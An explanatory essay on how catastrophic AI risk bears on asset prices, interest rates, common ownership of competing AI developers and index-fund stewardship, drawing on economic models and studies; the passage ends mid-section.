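Every long-lived asset loses value, and the fastest-growing companies lose the most because more of their value comes from distant profits. Once prices have adjusted, an investor gains nothing by moving from one long-lived asset to another. Short-term bonds barely fall, so an investor who foresaw the rise in h could avoid the 11% loss by holding them. But someone has to own the shares when the price falls, and holding bonds does not improve an investor's chance of survival.

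Only a lower h helps all owners at once. If h fell permanently from 0.5% to 0.4%, the value of the share would rise by 2.3%, from 22.2 to 22.7. A similar rise across a $150 trillion portfolio would be worth about $3.4 trillion. In the worked example of the three tests, a one-off cut of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of total loss was worth $150 billion. A permanent cut is worth about 23 times as much because it protects the owner every year. But the gain would show up in market prices only if other investors noticed that the danger had fallen.

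Extinction risk also raises safe interest rates, whereas the risk of a survivable disaster lowers them. In the earlier bond example, a 2% chance of a 30% fall in consumption lowered the rate from 5% to 1.1%. With a 2% chance of extinction instead, the bond would be worth 95.2 × 0.98 = 93.3 cents, and the rate would rise to 7.1%. People save for a disaster that would leave them poor, but they have less reason to save for a year they may not live to see, so borrowers have to offer them a higher rate.

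### What long-term interest rates suggest

If extinction risk raises interest rates, bond prices might reveal how much of it investors expect. Rapid growth should raise rates too, because people who expect to be much richer later want to borrow and spend now. A standard formula combines the two effects:

real interest rate = impatience + h + γ × growth,

where the real rate is the interest left after inflation. With impatience of 1%, γ = 1, growth of 2% and no extinction risk, the rate is 3%. If people were certain of 30% growth, it would be 31%.

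Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this reasoning to ask when investors expect transformative AI. By this they mean either AI that shares human values and pushes world growth above 30% a year, or unaligned AI that causes extinction. Expecting either one should raise long-term real interest rates. Using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, together with surveys of forecasters in 89 countries, they found that higher expected growth went with higher real rates. But no country in the data has had anything like 30% growth, so the link might not hold when growth is that fast.

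In the online post that first set out the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real interest rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or investors were badly underestimating it. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates.

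One objection, made in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, is that growth can take different forms. If it mostly brought new products, such as treatments nobody can buy today, people might want to save for them, and interest rates might not rise.

Share prices are even harder to interpret, because growth raises both future dividends and the rate at which investors discount them. Suppose g rises from 2% to 3% in the price formula with h = 0. If γ = 2, r rises from 6% to 8%, and the price falls from 25 to 20. If γ = 0.5, r rises only to 6.5%, and the price rises to 28.6. Chow and colleagues therefore prefer real interest rates to share prices as a gauge of what investors expect from AI.

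### What happened to bonds when companies released new models

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, measured how US government bond yields changed around major model releases in 2023 and 2024, when investors learned something about AI. Average yields at long maturities, the interest rates implied by the prices of long-term bonds, fell by more than 0.12 percentage points between fifteen trading days before a release and fifteen days after. The researchers repeated the calculation 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates to estimate the probability that chance would produce such a result. For 20-year bonds, it was 2%.

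The July 2026 version, which Andrews and Farboodi retitled *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. They split the releases by whether the median forecast for the arrival of general AI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, moved earlier or later. Yields fell markedly around the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier and showed no statistically clear change around the 13 where it moved later. The result holds when they drop any one release, but it weakens over longer periods. Across all 30 releases, after correcting for the number of bonds tested, the probability of a result this strong arising by chance was 3.9% over fifteen days either side and 13.2% over thirty.

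The fall in yields is surprising, since faster AI progress should raise them if it makes people expect either rapid growth or extinction. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the fall implies that an average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, or some mixture of the two.

Extreme outcomes in this model include both extinction and a world so rich that nobody needs money. An extra dollar is worthless in either, so both have the same effect on prices, and investors can't use bond prices to distinguish them.

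The estimates also look too large to take literally. If only the yearly chance of an extreme outcome had changed, the 30 releases together would have cut it by 2.93 percentage points. Investors would have had to put the chance at least that high to begin with, which compounds to about 59% over thirty years. Andrews and Farboodi accept that the estimates may seem surprisingly large and say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

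At least within their theory, they could rule out a change in the chance of doom or bliss as the whole explanation. If an ordinary government bond and an inflation-linked one pay out on the same date, a higher chance of extinction before then would cut both prices by the same percentage. But at maturities of nine years and longer, the ordinary bonds rose relative to the inflation-linked ones. Investors may, for example, have expected lower inflation.

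Several other mechanisms could make yields fall:

- Investors may have become more worried about a disaster they would survive, which lowers safe rates as in the Rietz and Barro model. Andrews and Farboodi found that greater uncertainty explained little, but their calculation used a bell-shaped distribution of growth, which gives very little weight to rare disasters.
- AI may enrich people who own shares while the people who set the price of safe bonds lose income. Caleb Maresca models this case in a paper whose abstract Marginal Revolution posted as *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Growth jumps from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero.
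- Faster growth would help the US government pay its debts, which would make its bonds safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, favour a more optimistic reading along these lines. But Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the cost of insuring against a US government default.

Economic theory doesn't firmly predict even the direction of the change. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) presents an earlier model, which assumes that richer households will control more of the AI labour when it arrives. In that model, competition for wealth raises interest rates well before the technology exists.

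The results also depend on which releases are studied. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied 47 models, including 23 that anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the releases of closed models and rose by about as much around the releases of open ones. The average change across all 47 was close to zero. Forecasts of when general AI would arrive had moved similarly for both groups, so investors may have been reacting to who would profit from the technology, or to something unrelated to AI.

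### How much danger could prices hide?

Low long-term rates are fairly good evidence that the investors who hold most of the money in bond markets do not expect 30% growth or a high chance of extinction soon. Smaller risks are hard to detect this way. A yearly extinction chance of 0.1% would raise interest rates by 0.1 percentage points, about as much as they moved around a single model release. Nobody could distinguish that from the effects of changes in inflation, government borrowing and central bank policy.

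Yet a 0.1% annual risk amounts to a 3% chance of extinction over thirty years. In the price formula, that annual risk lowers the value of the example share from 25 to 24.4, equivalent to a loss of $3.7 trillion on a $150 trillion portfolio. Diversified owners could therefore face a risk worth trillions that no one could detect in bond prices. Nor can anyone tell from prices whether investors have ignored the risk or considered it and judged it to be small.

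### When nobody knows the odds

The calculations so far assume that investors know h and how bad a disaster would be. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman considered the case where they have to estimate the risk from limited experience. His main result, which he called the dismal theorem, is that the average value of protection can then be infinite.

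Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, a one-in-10,000 chance that it falls to a hundredth, and so on, with each further tenfold fall ten times less likely. With γ = 2, a guaranteed dollar is worth 100 times as much as today in the first case and 10,000 times as much in the second. Multiplying these values by their probabilities gives 0.1, then 1, then 10, and the sum grows without limit because each step makes the dollar 100 times more valuable but only ten times less likely to be needed. Weitzman showed that uncertainty about how variable the future is can produce such a pattern, because a limited record can never rule out extremes.

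*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2026) cites Weitzman among the economists who support aggressive precaution when people are deeply uncertain about a catastrophe. But nobody acts as though protection had infinite value. Weitzman avoided an infinite value by setting a floor under consumption, based on how much people will pay to reduce their risk of death, and the value of protection then depends heavily on that floor. *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus 2011) objects that Weitzman's theorem holds only under special conditions: the chances of extreme losses must shrink slowly enough, and the value of an extra dollar must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero.

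The theorem does not give a universal owner an unlimited financial motive. A portfolio worth $150 trillion can't lose more than $150 trillion, even if nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe. Weitzman's argument concerns people who would be desperately poor after a disaster, and the value of today's shares doesn't reflect their need for money. Deep uncertainty affects an owner in a more ordinary way, by changing the value of shares. Suppose the yearly chance of extinction is equally likely to be zero or 1%. The share in the price formula is worth 25 if the chance is zero and 20 if it is 1%, for an average of 22.5. That is slightly more than the 22.2 it would be worth if the chance were known to be 0.5%, because the possibility of zero risk adds more to the expected value of distant dividends than the possibility of 1% risk takes away.

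### Several catastrophes at once

A diversified owner also faces pandemics, wars and climate change. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, showed that when protective measures are expensive, it may be best to prevent some catastrophes and not others, even if each measure would be worth its cost on its own.

In their model, suppose γ = 2 and people would give up 20% of their consumption forever to remove either of two dangers. Removing each one costs 18%, so removing either alone is worthwhile. But once people have removed the first danger, they expect to be better off in future, so further protection adds less. They would now give up only 16.7% to remove the second, which is less than the 18% it costs, so they should remove only one.

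This warning applies mainly to very large sacrifices. A measure that costs $50 billion takes 0.03% of a $150 trillion portfolio, so paying for it would hardly change the case for preventing a pandemic. A long halt to AI development might cost several percent of future income, and an owner would then have to compare it with everything else that the same sacrifice could achieve.

### Trading growth against survival

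A halt would also give up whatever AI might add to growth. In *The AI Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2024) asked how long people should use an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone. After T years, consumption is e^(0.1T) times its starting level and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−0.01T). Jones assumed that people value a year of life at six times a year's consumption, and looked for the T with the best combination of wealth and survival.

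The answer depends mainly on γ. With γ = 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to consume 55 times as much. With γ = 2, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction and consumption 57% higher. They stop sooner because extra consumption adds little to their well-being once they are comfortable, and they would be risking their lives for it. Jones found that people would take larger risks if AI also cured diseases, because it would then save lives as well as endanger them.

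An investor who looked only at share prices would tolerate much more extinction risk. In the formula D/(r + h − g), an extra percentage point of growth cancels an extra percentage point of extinction risk. With r fixed, the investor would accept a 1% yearly chance of extinction in return for dividends that grew slightly more than one point faster, and would keep making such trades however high the risk became. If r rises with growth, as Chow and colleagues expect, higher growth supports the price less or even lowers it. The investor might then oppose growth that would make almost everyone richer. In both cases, portfolio value is a poor guide to how much extinction risk to accept for faster growth.

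### Can an owner lose money by ceasing to exist?

A sceptic might say that a pension fund has no financial motive to prevent extinction, because the fund and its members would be gone and nobody would be left to record a loss.

The usual reply is that investors price in the loss beforehand. If they all learned today that the yearly chance of extinction was 0.5% instead of zero, the example share would fall at once from 25 to 22.2, and its owners would lose 11% of their investment while they were still alive. Someone retiring next month would have less to live on even if extinction never came. A measure that lowered h would restore part of the share's value while its owners could still use the money.

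This reply works only if other investors recognise the danger. If they think h is zero, the share stays at 25 and its owner has no loss to report. A fund that believes h is 0.5% can calculate that the share is worth 22.2, but its published accounts will use the market price. Its trustees would then have to justify spending money to prevent a loss that the accounts don't show.

A higher risk of extinction can also make people less willing to pay for safety, because it makes them more impatient (Growiec and Prettner 2025, cited by Tan). If a safety project's benefits arrive in twenty years, a yearly extinction chance of 0.5% until then reduces their present value by about 10%, and a chance of 3% reduces it by about 45%. The reduction is much smaller for projects that lower the risk sooner.

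The effect of a fall in share prices also depends on the type of owner. A saver with an index fund, or a sovereign wealth fund with no fixed promises to keep, becomes poorer. A pension fund that has promised its members set payments must compare its assets with what it owes. Suppose it has $25 billion in shares and owes pensions that match the dividends in value and timing. If h rises to 0.5%, the shares fall to $22.2 billion. The present value of the pensions also falls to $22.2 billion, because the fund will owe nothing if its members are dead, so it can cover its promises as well as before. This comparison leaves out the value members place on their own lives.

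A catastrophe with survivors would reduce the same fund's assets and increase the amount it needs to cover its pensions. Suppose it has $100 billion in shares and owes pensions worth $100 billion today, due in twenty years on average. A disaster cuts the value of the shares to $70 billion, and frightened savers push the safe interest rate down from 3% to 2%. The members are still alive and still owed their pensions. At the lower rate, the fund needs about $122 billion today to be sure of paying them, but it has only 58% of that.

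## Does owning several AI developers make an investor more cautious?

A diversified investor usually owns AI companies that compete with each other. This gives the investor a reason to discourage a race between them, because one company's gain is partly another's loss. But the investor may also have much of its money in AI, and so profit if the technology advances faster.

Suppose two developers compete, and one could race ahead by cutting short its testing. Racing would earn it 10, of which 8 is business taken from its rival. It would also add an expected loss of 5 from accidents, split equally between the two. Overall, the racing developer would gain 7.5 and its rival would lose 10.5. Someone who owns only the racing developer would therefore favour racing, while someone who owns both would lose 3.

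If the rival can race too, each developer gains 7.5 by racing, whatever the other does. But when both race, each ends up 3 worse off than if neither had. An investor with similar stakes in both would therefore want neither to race. An investor whose percentage stake in the rival is less than about 71% (7.5/10.5) of its stake in the first developer would still want the first developer to race.

### The evidence from airlines

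Economists have mostly studied this incentive as a threat to consumers. Common ownership means the same investors hold stakes in several competing companies. Tecu (2021), in *"Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership" at Seven Years*, lists the assumptions behind the argument that common ownership weakens competition: a company that competes less raises its competitors' profits, owners want to maximize the value of their whole portfolio, and companies take their owners' interests into account.

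Azar, Schmalz and Tecu tested the idea on US airlines in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2014). A standard measure of concentration adds up the squares of companies' market shares, so two airlines that split a route equally score 50² + 50² = 5,000, and a monopoly scores 10,000. They used a version that adds points when the same investors own several of the airlines. Two airlines with identical owners would score 10,000, the same as a monopoly. Ticket prices tended to rise on routes where common ownership increased. After BlackRock bought the fund manager Barclays Global Investors in 2009, prices rose more on routes where the purchase had created more overlap in ownership.

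Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022) argue in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry* that the measure is misleading because it mixes ownership with market shares, which can be linked to prices for other reasons. The link to prices remained large when they recalculated the measure with real market shares and made-up ownership, but disappeared when they used real ownership and made-up market shares. Azar and colleagues replied in *A Refutation of 'Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects'* that gaps in the records meant the made-up data did not hold market shares fixed as intended.

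The two sides also disagree about how to treat bankrupt airlines. At least one major airline was in bankruptcy protection in half of the quarters studied. Dennis and colleagues found a much weaker link when they assumed that shareholders lose control of a bankrupt airline. Tecu replies that the link becomes stronger if the bankrupt periods are left out.

Later studies have not settled the matter. *A Tale of Two Networks* (Ederer and Pellegrino, 2025) describes the evidence across industries as mixed. The incentive follows from simple arithmetic, but it is uncertain how far companies act on it. The airline studies also measure ticket prices, not safety.

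### What changes when the investor owns the customers too

A universal owner also owns the companies that buy from AI developers. *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar and Vives, 2025) shows that when an industry expands, its own prices fall, but companies in other industries benefit. An investor who owns those companies therefore wants the industry to produce more.

In their model, if each industry is a small part of the economy, the share of a company's price that exceeds its costs is

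(1/θ) × [s + (1 − s)λ₁ − λ₂],

where s is the company's market share and θ measures how easily buyers switch between industries. λ₁ is the weight the company puts on its rivals' profits, and λ₂ the weight it puts on profits in other industries. Take three equal rivals and θ = 3. If the companies care only about themselves, the markup is 11%. If each counts its rivals' profits at half the value of its own, the markup rises to 22%. If each also counts profits in other industries at half value, it falls to 6%.

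The airline data fit this pattern. Fares rose with common ownership among airlines and fell with common ownership between airlines and other industries. Ownership by the Big Three lowered fares overall. Barbara Novick of BlackRock argued similarly in 2019 that index funds gain nothing from weaker competition because they own the whole market.

For AI, this means an investor who owns only the developers has a clearer reason to slow them down than a universal owner, whose banks, retailers and manufacturers would benefit from cheap and plentiful AI. But an investor could want developers to sell as much of their current AI as possible while taking longer to develop the next model.

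### How the owners' interests might reach managers

Common ownership can have an effect without anyone telling an airline to raise the fare from Atlanta to Boston. Tecu describes several less direct ways this can happen. Shareholders can vote for directors who favour a less aggressive strategy, or urge "discipline" in meetings with managers. The same person may sit on the boards of two competitors. Common owners might also do nothing, and so put less pressure on managers to compete than an owner of a single company would.

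Common ownership may also affect companies through executive pay. *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* (Antón, Ederer and colleagues, 2023) presents a model in which chief executives work harder to cut costs when their pay depends heavily on results. Lower costs lead to lower prices, which hurt rivals, so investors who also own those rivals prefer weaker incentives. In the data, going from the 25th to the 75th percentile of common ownership was associated with a 10.5% weaker link between the chief executive's wealth and the company's performance. The link also weakened after a competitor joined the S&P 500, which led index funds to buy more of the competitor without changing who owned the company itself.

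Schneider's *Executive Incentives Under Common Ownership*, by contrast, found that the proportion of companies paying executives more for outperforming rivals rose from under one-third in 2010 to nearly two-thirds in 2021. The proportion was higher where the Big Three owned more of the company, and the Big Three tended to vote for such pay. An AI developer that paid its executives this way would encourage them to race.

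*Does Common Ownership Really Prompt Managers to Compete Less?* (2022) argues that managers may also side with shareholders who own no rivals, because a bigger and more profitable company can give managers more of what they want. Even if common owners do weaken managers' incentives, managers may not become more cautious. An executive with little reason to cut costs might move more slowly, but would not necessarily spend more on testing.

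### A race between three developers

Formal models of AI races go back at least to *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which found that more teams, and more enmity between them, can increase the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) offers a more detailed model that can be used to estimate the effect of overlapping ownership.

Three developers start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and work towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Going faster leaves less time to learn how to make the models safe, and a catastrophe at any developer wipes out all three. Finishing early improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value.

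Gan asks how much safer one more month would have to make the industry for a developer to accept the delay. The model measures safety by cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when the probability is small. If a common rule set one pace for all three and maximized their combined payoff, a month would only have to cut the hazard by r = 0.25 percentage points, the monthly discount rate. Delay would postpone the prize, but one of the three would still win it. A developer that chooses its own pace requires a cut of

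Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of developers, κ is how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percentage points. The first term is three times the discount rate because each developer ignores the losses it could inflict on the other two. The second term is the value of taking the prize from a rival. At the racing pace, the three developers finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months, with a 6% chance.

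Gan doesn't model investors who own several developers, but the derivation extends to them. Suppose each developer counts its rivals' payoffs at a weight w, where 0 means ignoring them and 1 means treating them like its own. Taking the prize from a rival is then worth only 1 − w as much, and the developer counts some of the danger to the others. The hurdle becomes

[Nr + κ(N − 1)π(1 − w)] / [1 + w(N − 1)].

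The table matches these hurdles with the catastrophe probabilities that Gan calculates for other cases with the same hurdle.

| Weight on rivals' payoffs | Cut in hazard needed to accept a month's delay | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 points | 75% |
| 0.23 | 4.5 points | 49% |
| 0.42 | 2.75 points | 33% |
| 0.83 | 0.75 points | 12% |
| 1 | 0.25 points | 6% |

Even a modest weight lowers the hurdle considerably, but investors might need large stakes to produce that weight. Economists often assume that a company maximizes the sum of its shareholders' incomes, weighted by their stakes. Suppose a fund owns 20% of every developer, and a different founder owns the other 80% of each. Then w = 0.2²/(0.2² + 0.8²), or about 0.06, and the hurdle only falls from 8.3 to 7.0 points. If the fund owned 60% of each developer and the founders 40%, w would be 0.69 and the hurdle would be 1.3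 points.

These calculations may overstate the influence of a small stake. Azar and Vives measure control by how often a shareholder's votes could decide an election, which gives complete control to anyone with 51%. By that measure, the fund with 20% would have no effect.

The investor also needs influence over every developer. If one developer alone slowed to the common pace, the other two would only cut the share of computing power they spend on research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, and this drop is about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve.

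Gan chose the numbers for illustration, and the results are sensitive to them. If racing carried a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the racing hurdle would be 1.7 points, and a common rule would lower the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The common rule is also based only on the developers' value, and leaves out what a universal owner's other companies could lose in a catastrophe or gain from AI.

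### When partial overlap makes no difference

In the race that Tan models, two rivals are close to deploying a powerful AI, and each expects the other to deploy if it waits. Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, and there is a 20% chance of a disaster that costs each side 400. The side that deploys first can expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400 − 10 = −10. The side that waits can expect −80, because it faces the same risk of disaster with no chance of the prize. So each prefers to deploy first, even at an expected loss. A worse disaster would not change this choice, because it would lower both expected values equally.

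An investor who owns both sides can expect a payoff of −90 and would want neither to deploy. With only partial overlap in ownership, each side still prefers to go first. If each gives the other's payoff a weight of w, going first is better than waiting by 70 × (1 − w), which is positive for any w below 1. The investor can help only by holding back both sides at once.

Rivals may also restrain themselves without a common owner. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and both firms are in danger whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of that research. The firms race when the danger is low, but keep pace with safety research out of self-interest when it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, they could settle into either pattern, and a common owner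 might help them choose the safer one. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, since a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

### Who owns stakes in whom

The stakes that diversified investors hold in the leading AI companies are uneven, and many are indirect.

| Company | How a diversified fund might own part of it |
|---|---|
| Google | Directly, through shares in its parent company, Alphabet |
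| Nvidia | Directly |
| Anthropic | Directly since November 2026, and through Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and venture capital funds |
| OpenAI | Through Microsoft, Nvidia and venture capital funds |
| xAI | Through SpaceX, which bought it in February 2026 |

Microsoft put its stake in OpenAI's for-profit company at about 27% in October 2025. The following month, Anthropic announced that Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion in it and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Court documents made public in March 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, without voting rights. Google also invested in SpaceX in 2015. New share issues have probably changed these percentages.

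A fund that owned 1% of both Alphabet and Microsoft would have had 1% of Google but only 0.27% of OpenAI through Microsoft. In the opening example, a fund with stakes in that ratio would want Google to race, because its stake in the rival is 27% of its stake in Google, well below the 71% threshold. The fund also has no vote at OpenAI, since any influence that comes with Microsoft's stake belongs to Microsoft.

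Pension funds often reach AI developers through venture capital funds. Some of the largest US public pension plans stood to profit from Anthropic, according to Hornstein's *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*. A hypothetical pension plan that supplied 5% of the money in a venture fund owning 2% of Anthropic would have an indirect stake of 0.1%. At Anthropic's value of $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, that stake would be worth $1.75 billion before the venture fund's fees. The fund's manager would normally cast the votes, as with other pooled funds.

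When AI developers race, they buy more chips from Nvidia, and much of what they spend becomes Nvidia's profit. This spending is a cost to the developers' shareholders, but those who also own Nvidia recover part of it.

### How much AI an index fund holds

A fund that weights companies by market value ends up with more of its money in AI companies as their share prices rise. If it has $20 in AI companies and $80 in others, and the AI shares double, AI grows from a fifth of the fund to a third without the fund buying anything.

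Ten companies made up more than a third of the S&P 500's value in December 2025 (Tsekova and Hajric, 2025, *Quant who said passive era is 'worse than Marxism' doubles down*). The ten include Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, which depend on AI to very different degrees. One private investor's rough count put AI developers and their hardware and infrastructure suppliers at nearly 30% of a Vanguard fund that tracks the index.

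S&P 500 funds did not yet hold Anthropic in November 2026. After its first day of trading, the company made up about 1.1% of the world's stock-market value. AI, broadly defined, could therefore plausibly make up a third of a US index fund, but that figure is probably too high for a global fund.

### How much risk would the owner accept for faster progress?

Suppose AI is a third of a portfolio, and faster progress would raise its value by 10%. The whole portfolio would grow by 3.3%, to 1.033 times its current value. If faster progress also brings a chance p of losing everything, an owner who maximizes expected value breaks even when

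(1 − p) × 1.033 = 1,

which gives p = 1 − 1/1.033, or about 3.2%. The owner would accept any smaller chance of total loss.

The result depends on where AI's gains come from. If 80% of those gains came from other companies in the portfolio, as in the opening example, the portfolio would grow by only 0.67%, and the owner would accept at most a 0.7% chance of catastrophe. If AI took nothing from the other companies and raised their value by 5%, the limit would be 6.3%. Diversification therefore makes an owner more cautious about AI that mainly moves profits between companies, and less cautious about AI that makes most companies more profitable.

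Most people dislike large losses more than this calculation allows. Under the 1/c^γ rule for the value of an extra dollar, an owner with γ of 1 or more would refuse any chance of being left with nothing, however small. A catastrophe that leaves survivors might instead destroy 90% of the portfolio. With γ = 2, well-being can be written as −1/c, and the owner breaks even when

(1 − p)/1.033 + p/0.1 = 1,

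or p = 0.36%. The table shows how quickly the acceptable risk falls as γ rises.

| γ | Highest acceptable chance of losing 90% |
|---|---|
| 0 (maximizes expected value) | 3.6% |
| 1 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 0.36% |
| 3 | 0.06% |

When the risk is extinction, the value people place on their lives matters more than γ. If they value a year of life at six times a year's consumption, as Jones assumed, and the portfolio pays for all their consumption, they would accept about a 0.5% chance of extinction for the 3.3% gain. A fund that maximized expected returns on their behalf would accept six times that risk.

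### When the owner profits from the harm

A portfolio can also grow because other people have become poorer. Suppose the economy produces 100 a year, of which workers receive 60 in wages and owners 40 in profits. AI lets companies replace some workers and pay the rest less, so wages fall to 50 and profits rise to 50. If investors expect the change to last, share prices rise by about 25%, even though the economy produces no more. An owner who maximized expected value would accept a 20% chance of losing everything for that gain.

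Owners can profit at consumers' expense as well. Ederer and Pellegrino estimated the effect of common ownership if US public companies took their shareholders' stakes in competitors into account. In 2021, it would have raised profits by $1.133 trillion and cost consumers $2.399 trillion, or about $2.10 for each dollar of extra profit. The estimate assumes that owners influence how companies compete, which the airline studies leave in doubt. But it shows that if a developer's owners agree that it should compete less, AI could become more expensive without becoming safer.

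A pension fund whose members are still working has a reason to oppose a shift from wages to profits, even if the shift raises the fund's returns. A member might have $200,000 in savings and expect to earn $60,000 a year for another 20 years. If share prices rise by 25% and wages fall by a sixth, as in the example, the member gains $50,000 in savings and loses $200,000 in wages, before discounting. A retired member with the same savings gains $50,000 and loses no wages. The working member would need $800,000 in savings to break even.

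Job losses can also hurt the fund itself. Rising share prices help a fund pay the set pensions it has promised, but it receives fewer contributions if its members lose their jobs. How much this matters depends on the members' occupations and ages. A fund for young office workers might lose many contributors to AI, while a fund whose members are mostly retired would lose few.

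## Do fund managers act on harms to the whole economy?

When one company harms many others, savers and pension funds bear the loss, but fund managers cast most of the shareholder votes. Climate change is the longest-running test of whether managers act on such losses. Large investors have discussed it as a threat to whole portfolios since at least 2011, many companies report their emissions, and US funds must publish their votes.

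### How much of the gain a manager keeps

Bebchuk and Hirst (2019) argue in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* that index fund managers do too little to improve even individual companies. Suppose a manager's funds hold $1 billion of a company's shares, and closer oversight would raise the shares' value by 0.1%, or $1 million. The clients would want the manager to spend up to $1 million on it. But the manager pays for the work, and its only reward is a fee. If the fee is 0.1% of assets a year, an extra $1 million in assets brings in $1,000 a year, which is worth $10,000 today at a discount rate of 10%. The manager therefore has no reason to spend more than $10,000, or 1% of the gain.

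More generally, a manager keeps a share θ of any gain, roughly its yearly fee divided by the discount rate. Clients want the manager to keep spending until an extra dollar adds only one dollar to their savings, but the manager stops when an extra dollar adds 1/θ dollars, or $100 in the example. The average fees that Bebchuk and Hirst cite are 0.30% at BlackRock, 0.17% at State Street and 0.09% at Vanguard, so θ is about 3%, 1.7% and 0.9%. Vanguard is unusual because its funds own it and it appears to run at no profit, but its leaders may still want the business to grow.

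Competition between managers doesn't fix this. If one manager makes a company more valuable, every rival fund that tracks the same index gains equally, so the manager can't advertise better returns. If it raised its fees to cover the work, its clients would earn less than its rivals' clients.

The same problem affects the AI campaign in the earlier example, where an owner of 1% of the market could justify spending up to $100 million for a one-in-ten chance of success. A manager that held the 1% for clients and kept 1% of the gain could justify spending only $1 million. A $20 million campaign would be a good investment for the clients but would lose the manager about $19 million on average.

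### How much time the managers spend

In 2019, BlackRock had 45 stewardship staff, Vanguard 21 and State Street 12, and each manager held shares in more than 11,000 companies. Bebchuk and Hirst assumed a cost of $300,000 per person and estimated that each manager spent less than 0.2% of its fee income from shares on stewardship. Even if the staff took no holidays and did nothing else, BlackRock had less than four working days of staff time a year for each $1 billion holding, and the other two had less than two.

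The teams have grown since then. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The End of Unified Stewardship and the Rise of Fragmented Governance* (2026) gives more recent figures.

| | BlackRock | Vanguard | State Street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff in 2019 | 45 | 21 | 12 |
| Latest count | Over 60 (2024) | Over 60 (2023) | About 40 (2024) |
| Proposals voted on in 2024 | 167,973 | 182,241 | Over 214,000 |
| Proposals per staff member | About 2,800 | About 3,040 | Over 5,350 |
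| Talks with companies in 2024 | 3,384 | 1,931 | Over 1,300 |

In 2025, BlackRock voted on 154,000 proposals at 16,500 shareholder meetings. Sixty people each working 250 eight-hour days could spend about 47 minutes on each proposal if they did nothing else. BlackRock also held 2,300 conversations with companies that year. Many of the votes are routine, but a vote on an AI developer's safety testing would not be.

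If index funds concentrate on economy-wide risks, as Gordon thinks they should, the hours they spend on each company matter less, because a manager can study such a risk once and apply the same policy to thousands of companies. Bebchuk and Hirst reply that managers still need time to fit a general policy to each company's circumstances.

### Why managers avoid fights

Managers also have reasons to side with company executives, who have the money and political influence to campaign for limits on the Big Three's power. Bebchuk and Hirst imagine that the Big Three could tie executive pay to results and force out weak chief executives, raising the value of their portfolios by 5%. They argue that the managers would have reason to avoid this strategy even if they knew it would work.

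The voting figures fit this account. Between 2012 and 2018, the Big Three voted against executive pay less than half as often as the largest managers that pick their own shares, according to Harvard Magazine's *Index funds defer to corporate management*. In the 2024–25 season, BlackRock supported 98.7% of directors standing for re-election at S&P 500 companies and Vanguard supported 99.3%, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. State Street opposed more directors, voting against 10.7% in a separate sample of 2025 elections reported in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Divergent Mandates* (2026). High support gives directors who do their jobs badly little reason to fear a vote against them, though it may simply mean that most directors do their jobs well.

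Private meetings have become riskier too. Under guidance that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued in February 2025, an investor with more than 5% of a company may have to file a more detailed ownership report if it suggests that it will oppose directors unless the company changes course. BlackRock held 2,584 meetings with companies in the year to June 2025, 28% fewer than the year before, according to BNN Bloomberg's *BlackRock, Vanguard scale back company talks as new guidance bites* (2025). Vanguard's fell by 44% in the second quarter of 2025, according to Cooley's *How Do You Engage When The "Big 3" Have Split in Half?*

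### What a loyal manager would still leave out

Tallarita (2023), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, assumes that managers serve their clients faithfully and still expects little from them on climate change.

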